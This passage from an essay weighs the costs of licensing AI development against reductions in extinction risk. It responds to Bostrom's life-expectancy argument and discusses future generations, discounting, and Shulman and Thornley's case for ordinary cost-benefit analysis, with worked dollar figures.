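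In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. The arithmetic behind the 97% figure would also make it acceptable to kill 96% of people for certain if the survivors could live for 1,400 years. Most people would reject that trade, so average life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters.

The largest omission is deliberate. Bostrom considers only people who are alive now and leaves out future generations, whose existence depends on humanity surviving.

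### Future generations and losses that never end

Suppose a hundred more generations of the same size could follow the present one. If we value their lives as much as our own, L becomes about a hundred times larger. With an indirect cost of $1 trillion, p* falls from 0.3% to 0.003%.

This holds only if licensing doesn't impose costs on those generations too. A one-month postponement costs $83 billion no matter how many generations follow, because people born later still get the full benefit. But a permanent loss of $83 billion a year adds up to about $250 trillion over a hundred generations of 30 years each. With the larger L, and e still at 10%, p* would be 0.0002% for the postponement and 0.7% for the permanent loss.

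Most of the losses from licensing are probably delays, because if one developer abandons a useful product, another will eventually build it. A permanent lag behind the frontier is an intermediate case, because it causes losses every year until growth stops or the government ends the rule. Political losses are the most likely to last, since later generations would also be harmed if licensing helped one company or government gain power that nobody could take back.

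A temporary delay for humanity can be a permanent loss for an individual, such as someone who dies of cancer a month before a cure arrives. This is why delay looks so harmful in Bostrom's estimate for living people. His earlier work, from 2003, also counted future people and found that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

Discounting reduces the difference between the two views. At 3% a year, losing $50 billion every year forever is equivalent to losing about $1.7 trillion today. But the same rate gives almost no weight to the lives of distant generations, so we can't apply it to the costs of licensing but not to L.

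If future generations count fully and humanity could survive for millions of years, L becomes so large that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction justifies almost any cost. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base policy on this reasoning, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

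At $10 million a life, lowering the chance of everyone's death by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $3.4 trillion to Americans alone. A licence that achieved this could have large indirect costs and still be worthwhile. If it lowered the chance by only 0.001 percentage points, it would be worth $34 billion, which is less than the cost of delaying a benefit of $1 trillion a year by one month.
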